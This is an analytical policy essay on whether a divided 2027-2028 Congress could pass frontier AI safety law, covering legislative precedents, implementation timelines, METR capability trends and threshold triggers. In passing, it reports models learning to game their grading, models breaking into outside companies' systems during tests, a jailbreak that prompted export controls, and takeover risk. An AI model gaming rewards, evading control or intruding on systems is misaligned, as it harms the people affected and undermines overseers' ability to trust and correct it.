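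But a compromise needs terms that both sides prefer to current law, and the state laws make such terms hard to find. A light federal law that overrode the state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than before, so most Democrats would refuse it. If it left the state laws in place, companies would still have to follow each state's rules, so Trump and the industry would gain very little.

Current law is also likely to move in the Democrats' favour. They won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. If several of those states pass frontier laws in 2027, companies will want a single federal standard more than they do now, and they may press Trump to accept real safety duties in exchange for one. That compromise would be stricter than the one Londono has in mind.

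A deal may be easier on subjects the states can't handle well. Only the federal government can test models against classified information about weapons, control chip exports, or exempt companies from federal antitrust law. Congress could write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and give it more money without taking up the dispute over preemption. The industry supported a similar bill in 2024. Such a bill seems to be the AI safety legislation Trump would be most likely to sign, but it would do much less than the FRONTIER Act.

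The opposing prediction is that Democrats will pass a strict bill so that Trump vetoes it, then campaign on the veto in 2028. Gilmour's count of vetoed bills, described earlier, shows that opposition Congresses have often done this. AI regulation is popular, and Trump has called the danger from AI a hoax, so the contrast would be easy to explain to voters.

Hickenlooper's letter is the clearest public sign of an electoral motive. He wrote that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election, and that a select committee could help make them the party Americans trust on AI. But he also wrote that they had to show they could deliver, which suggests a motive to pass laws. Lori Trahan's record suggests the same motive, since she spent most of 2026 negotiating with Republicans. Other Democrats wanted sweeping rules instead of a compromise. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides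 Democrats in Congress* (2026) described this split in June.

The timing of the bill would help show which group had won. A veto in the spring of 2027 would no longer be news by the election, so a party looking for a campaign issue would have reason to send the bill in the summer of 2028. A bill that reaches Trump in 2027, with Republican sponsors and something he has asked for, would more likely be a sincere attempt to pass a law.

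### What divided governments have passed

David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) lists 267 important laws that Congress enacted between 1947 and 1990. Congresses passed almost as many on average when the president and Congress belonged to different parties (11.7) as under unified government (12.8), although Mayhew had expected a larger difference.

The stage of the presidential term mattered more. After accounting for other influences, Mayhew estimated that Congress passed about three and a half more important laws in the first half of a term than in the second. New presidents arrive with a programme and some goodwill, and both fade. The 120th Congress falls in the second half of Trump's term, but the pattern may apply less to the frontier bills, because it partly reflects presidents pushing their own proposals and these bills never depended on Trump to push them.

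Sarah Binder replied that Mayhew had counted only the laws that passed. Twelve laws is a good record if Congress faced 15 major problems and a poor one if it faced 40. In *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* (1999), she used New York Times editorials to list the issues on each Congress's agenda, then worked out what share of them ended without a law. Divided government did increase that share, as did large policy differences between the House and Senate and a shortage of moderates in both parties. In a 2014 paper, *Polarized We Govern?*, Binder estimated that stalemate sometimes affected three-quarters of the most prominent issues.

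Binder's method relies on newspaper editorials, which are an imperfect guide to what Congress was trying to do. But it suits frontier AI better than Mayhew's because AI safety is now plainly on the agenda, and her method estimates the chance that an issue on the agenda becomes law. Two of her three causes of deadlock will be present in 2027. The third should be weaker because Democrats will control both chambers.

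### The Clean Air Act and welfare reform

The Congress that passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 had almost the same party split as the 2027-2028 Congress. Democrats held 260 House seats and 55 Senate seats, and George H. W. Bush was president. Ronald Reagan had opposed new controls on acid rain for most of the 1980s, as had powerful Democrats from coal and car-making states. Bush promised action in his 1988 campaign and sent Congress a bill in July 1989.

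In early 1990 the Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, concluded that he didn't have the votes to end a filibuster of the committee's stronger bill, so he spent weeks rewriting it in private with the White House. Bush later threatened to veto the bill if senators added benefits for coal miners who lost their jobs, and the amendment failed by one vote. Both chambers passed the final text by wide margins in late October, ten days before the midterms, and Bush signed it on 15 November, 16 months after proposing it.

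In this case, a filibuster and a veto threat shaped the law without stopping it, much as Londono expects, but the president wanted a law. The main changes since the 1980s were a new president and a new Senate majority leader, so the closest equivalent for frontier AI may be a new president in 2029.

Welfare reform is a closer match for the 2027-2028 calendar. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 midterms, halfway through Bill Clinton's first term, and Clinton vetoed their welfare plans twice, in December 1995 and January 1996. By that summer they could have sent him a third bill to veto and let their presidential candidate, Bob Dole, campaign on the veto, but many House Republicans preferred to have an achievement to show voters. Republicans dropped the Medicaid changes Clinton opposed, and he signed the rest on 22 August 1996, 75 days before the election.

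The 1996 welfare law is strong evidence that an opposition Congress does not always want a veto, but weaker evidence that Trump would sign an AI bill. Clinton had promised to change the welfare system and was running for re-election, so a third veto would have hurt him politically. Trump has made no such promise on AI, and the Constitution bars him from another term.

Congress has also regulated an unpopular industry over a president's objection. In October 1992, four weeks before a presidential election, it overrode Bush's veto of a bill to control cable television prices, by 308 to 114 in the House and 74 to 25 in the Senate. This was the only one of his 44 vetoes that Congress overrode. Voters could see the problem on their monthly cable bills. A bill on data centres and electricity prices would have the same advantage, unlike a bill requiring safety frameworks.

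### Openings before the 2028 campaign

At the pace of the Clean Air Act, a bill that Congress took up in January 2027 would be ready in May 2028, when the presidential nominations would be largely settled. Democrats could move faster because they already have draft bills. If committees approved one by the summer of 2027, it could reach the floors of both chambers that autumn, about a year before the election. Republican members would be freest to vote for it then, though Trump would have no particular reason to sign it.

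The defence bill due in December 2027 looks like a better chance to pass an AI provision. Democratic chairs will negotiate it, so a hostile chair is less likely to keep the provision out, and Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block it. Congress overrode his veto of the annual defence bill on 1 January 2021. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, also pointed to must-pass bills when he told Reuters that AI legislation was much more likely than people expected, Claims Journal reported. The provision would have to be modest enough for Republican negotiators to accept, since the defence bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate.

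The equivalent of Clinton's signature would fall on 24 August 2028, so in practice Congress would have to finish before its August recess. A deal would need Republicans in Congress who feared facing voters without an AI law, and Thune, Kennedy and Young all hold seats that are up that year. It would also need Democrats who would rather pass a law than campaign on the lack of one. If either group is missing, a vetoed bill would be most useful as a campaign issue in the summer of 2028.

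The importance of the lame-duck session will depend on the result of the election on 7 November 2028. If a Democrat wins the presidency, Democrats will have little reason to accept Trump's terms ten weeks before he leaves, just as Republicans had little reason to accept Schumer's in December 2024. If Democrats lose the presidency and the Senate, they will have until 3 January 2029 to get what they can.

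## How long laws take to apply, and how far AI moves meanwhile

Frontier AI laws rarely take effect as soon as they are signed. Companies get time to prepare, and agencies need time to hire staff and write rules. Any such law that Congress passes in 2027 or 2028 will mostly govern models released a year or more later.

### The delay, stage by stage

The table gives the length of each stage in months, rounded. The count for Illinois starts on 11 May 2026, when the frontier text replaced the loan bill. The FRONTIER Act has not passed, so its first figure assumes the pace of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Its other figures come from deadlines in the July text.

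| Stage | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to final passage | 8 | 3 | Under 1 | 16 (assumed) |
| Final passage to signature | Under 1 | 6 | 1 | Under 1 |
| Signature to first duty in force | 3 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Signature to published safety frameworks | 3 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Signature to first outside audit | No audit | No audit | 18 | 12 |
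| Introduction to published safety frameworks | 12 | 22 | 20 | About 28 |

Penalties have no row because the government can seek them as soon as a duty is in force.

The political stages often took less time than the wait for requirements to apply. Illinois legislators passed their bill in 18 days, then gave developers 18 months before the first audit. California's law applied soonest after signature, but its framework requirement took 23 months to take effect if the count starts with SB 1047, which was introduced in February 2024 and later vetoed.

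Elections can directly affect only the first two rows. Legislators set the later dates when they write the bill, so they could choose earlier ones in any year.

The FRONTIER Act's requirements would take effect in stages. Developers would have to publish a report with each new model from the day of enactment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its main rules. Large developers would need a framework, a registration and an auditor within a year. The strictest duty, continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation, would begin a year after the department licensed the first such organisation. Since the licensing rules could take up to six months, that duty would probably begin 18 months after enactment at the earliest.

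| If enacted in | Rules due | Frameworks and auditors due | Licensed assessments, at the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027, in the defence bill | June 2028 | December 2028 | June 2029 |
| May 2028, at the Clean Air Act's pace | November 2028 | May 2029 | November 2029 |
| March 2029, under a new president | September 2029 | March 2030 | September 2030 |

These dates optimistically assume that officials meet their deadlines. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the official who must write all the rules. In comments on another federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cited a precedent for delay. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of the incidents companies must report was still not settled.

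### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks the model can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the professionals took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

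A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The latest doubling time in news coverage is four months, from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which covers the plot METR updated on 20 November. By May, METR's old tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the update adds much longer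 ones. It finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Even with the longer tasks, the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

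METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate rests on an internal version of a general capability index, not on time horizons, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

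### The arithmetic of a two-year Congress

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* months. A Congress lasts 24 months, which is enough time for six doublings at four months each (64-fold growth) or twelve at two months each (about 4,100-fold growth).

| Period | Months | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
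| SB 53, introduction to duties | 12 | 3 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| SB 315, signature to audits | 18 | 6 times | 23 times | 512 times |
| One Congress | 24 | 11 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The two-month column assumes that the whole field moves twice as fast as the four-month trend. METR has not measured a two-month doubling time, and a doubled rate at one company does not establish one for the whole field. With the 1.4 figure, there would be 8.4 doublings during one Congress, an increase of about 340 times.

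Small changes in the assumed growth rate therefore change the result enormously, which is a good reason to distrust any single number. Starting from tasks of 16 hours, growth of 64 times gives tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of one person's work. Growth of 4,096 times gives more than 30 years of work, and nobody has tasks that long to test a model on. A legislator can safely conclude only that models will probably be much more capable at the end of a Congress than when a law was drafted at its start.

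A tenfold gain in the length of tasks AI can complete is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

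### Why a longer horizon is not the same as more danger

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that software can check, while most real work is messier. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Company data also suggest that AI's performance in real work lags behind benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both measures doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months, or most of a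 two-year Congress. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the true lag may be longer.

The danger a model poses also depends on whether it tries to evade control, what systems it can reach, who is using it, and how well potential victims have prepared, none of which task length measures. A model with a modest time horizon on software tasks could still give useful help with a biological weapon. A model that can do a month of programming may pose little risk if it reliably follows instructions and its developer limits its access. Task length is most relevant to cyberattacks, because METR's tests include hacking. Attackers can also retry after a failure, so a 50% success rate is more alarming in hacking than it would be in a hospital.

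### What the forecasts imply for waiting until 2029

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Forbes Australia reported the remark in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

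Christiano's three-year period ends in November 2029. A law signed by a new president in March 2029 would not require safety frameworks until four months after the period ends. A provision in the December 2027 defence bill would require frameworks about eleven months before the period ends and licensed assessments about five months before, if there were no delays. Anyone who shares Christiano's view should want duties that apply on enactment, and should prefer a weaker law now to a stronger one in 2029.

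The waiting model in the discussion of strategic disagreement illustrates the same point with numbers. In that model, a party should take the deal if the expected harm from delay exceeds 25 points. Christiano gave no percentage for the risk, so suppose it is 20% and the party values the harm at 5,000 points. The expected harm is then 1,000 points, so the law on offer would be worth taking if it removed more than one-fortieth of the risk. The weak point is the assumption that the law would remove any of the risk, since a rule that makes companies publish their own safety plans might not.

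The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the critical period to come even sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly meaning AI systems that a company would rather keep than the best human team in the world, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish member of the group had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. If the new forecast is right, even the first session of the next Congress is late. But the forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company and on METR's guess about how much of the speed-up came from AI. The forecasters also published quickly and allowed for modelling errors.

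In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast the effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that software can check and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's failed evaluation designs are consistent with that gap.

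In their view, waiting until 2029 matters less, because harm would not grow as fast as capabilities. They still want institutional reform and more societal resilience, and institutions take the longest to build. A licensing office that Congress creates in 2029 would still be hiring in 2030. So the two camps could agree to fund federal testing and set up incident reporting in 2027, even if they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

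AI can also cause some harms without being a superhuman researcher or transforming the economy. By the summer of 2026, models had already broken into outside companies' systems during tests.

### Executive action in June 2026

The president can act without waiting for a session of Congress. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for developers to share frontier models with the government before release so that it can review their security risks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the review can last up to 30 days and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

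On 12 June the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department used an export-control power that Congress had already delegated to it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after private talks. On 26 June OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the Trump administration. These details come from a letter by five Democratic senators, published by Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

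The Commerce Department's action affected a developer in less than a day, far faster than any frontier statute has. New York took 22 months to get from a bill to a legal duty. The department's action also makes it less plausible that this administration would never restrict a model, whatever the president says about AI risk.

The department acted quickly but did not disclose its security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The senators complained that companies had no public standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. They warned that customers who can't rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones, and reported that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. They also asked for a framework set out in law.

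Export controls are a poor substitute for a law. They govern foreign access, and they worked as a domestic ban only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its domestic ones. They cannot require a safety framework or an incident report. Any Commerce Secretary can also lift them at once, just as the next president can revoke an executive order.

### Duties that start when a model reaches a threshold

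Congress could instead pass a law whose heavier duties take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. The timing of the vote would then matter less, because legislators could pass the law in a politically quiet year, before the duties were needed.

Such a trigger could also help the parties agree, because parties that disagree about the future can each accept a conditional bargain that neither would accept outright. Members who think the risk is a hoax would give up little, since they expect the duties never to apply, while members who share Christiano's view would expect them to apply soon.

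Deciding when a developer has crossed the line is difficult. Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR and Anthropic had looked at much the same private data and read it differently. A company facing a fine or a ban would have much more reason to argue. A statutory trigger would need an inspector with a legal right to the data and the authority to decide.

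Choosing what to measure is also hard. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that no agreed methods exist for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control or help with biological weapons. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's own figures in reply but warns of drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a model could become much more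 capable without its loss changing.

The FRONTIER Act has one trigger of this kind, the emergency power to restrict a model. A licensed assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This trigger needs no numerical threshold, but an official must be willing to use it. Until assessors are licensed, the department would depend mainly on developers' own reports of incidents and risks.

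### Rules finished late in a presidential term

A law can also let an agency set the details and update them without a new vote in Congress, though the agency's rulemaking has its own timetable.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a federal rule through a joint resolution. The Senate can pass the resolution by simple majority, without a cloture vote, if it acts in time. The president must sign it, or Congress must override a veto. Presidents seldom agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the power matters mostly when a new president takes over.

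The Congressional Review Act gives Congress roughly 60 working days to use a fast procedure for cancelling a new agency rule. If the session ends before then, the next session gets a new period. As a result, rules that agencies finish after about the summer of an election year go before the next Congress and possibly a new president. In 2017 Republicans cancelled more than a dozen late Obama-era rules this way. Once Congress has cancelled a rule, the agency can't issue one that is substantially the same unless a later law allows it.

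The FRONTIER Act's rules could easily fall into this period. If Congress enacted the bill in December 2027, the rules would be due in mid-June 2028, and a two-month delay might expose them to cancellation. If it did so in May 2028, they would be due in November and would certainly be exposed. A new Republican president could cancel strict rules, while a new Democratic president might want to cancel weak rules from Trump's appointees but would then have to write replacements different enough to be legal.

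Cancelling the rules would leave the statute in force, so large developers would still have to publish frameworks and hire auditors a year after enactment. But the licensed assessments would never begin, because their deadline is counted from the first licence, and the department can't issue one without rules. Legislators who expect a bill to pass late in a term therefore have a reason to put the most important duties in the statute itself.

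### The case against legislating early

Apart from bargaining, the strongest reason for delay is that early laws may fix the wrong rules in place. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act share, is already an example. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, did not exceed it. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the count includes reinforcement learning and called the news very bad for plans to monitor AI through computing power. A commenter argued in reply that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more. If so, the company would still count as a frontier developer, but many of its capable models would fall outside the duties.

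The FRONTIER Act would make this harder to fix. It directs the Under Secretary to keep the threshold at a level that captures dangerous models, and to consider improvements in efficiency when doing so. But it only lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold, and more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

Flawed federal laws can stay in force for decades. A 1986 law still lets investigators obtain emails older than 180 days without a warrant, although a federal appeals court has ruled the practice unconstitutional. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to change the law, but the Senate never passed the bill. Amending a flawed frontier AI law would take the same 60 Senate votes and presidential signature as passing it.

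Drafters can make a law less likely to be outdated by the time it applies. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the FRONTIER Act does this by licensing outside organisations to judge each company's safety plan, instead of writing technical standards into law. Under the bill, an organisation can lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. This leaves the hard questions to the assessors, but an assessor can change a test in weeks.

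State laws are less permanent. Colorado replaced its AI law before the original took effect, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act within about three months of the governor signing it. Both rewrites weakened the original laws, so making laws easy to amend helps their opponents at least as much as it helps legislators correct errors.

The argument for delay also depends on legislators knowing more later. They will learn something by waiting, but much of what they need, such as incident reports and audits of safety plans, will exist only if a law requires it. That favours starting with reporting and testing duties, which are fairly easy to correct, and leaving release bans and numerical limits until regulators have seen the results. The risk, as Christiano describes, is that the most dangerous models arrive before the second law.
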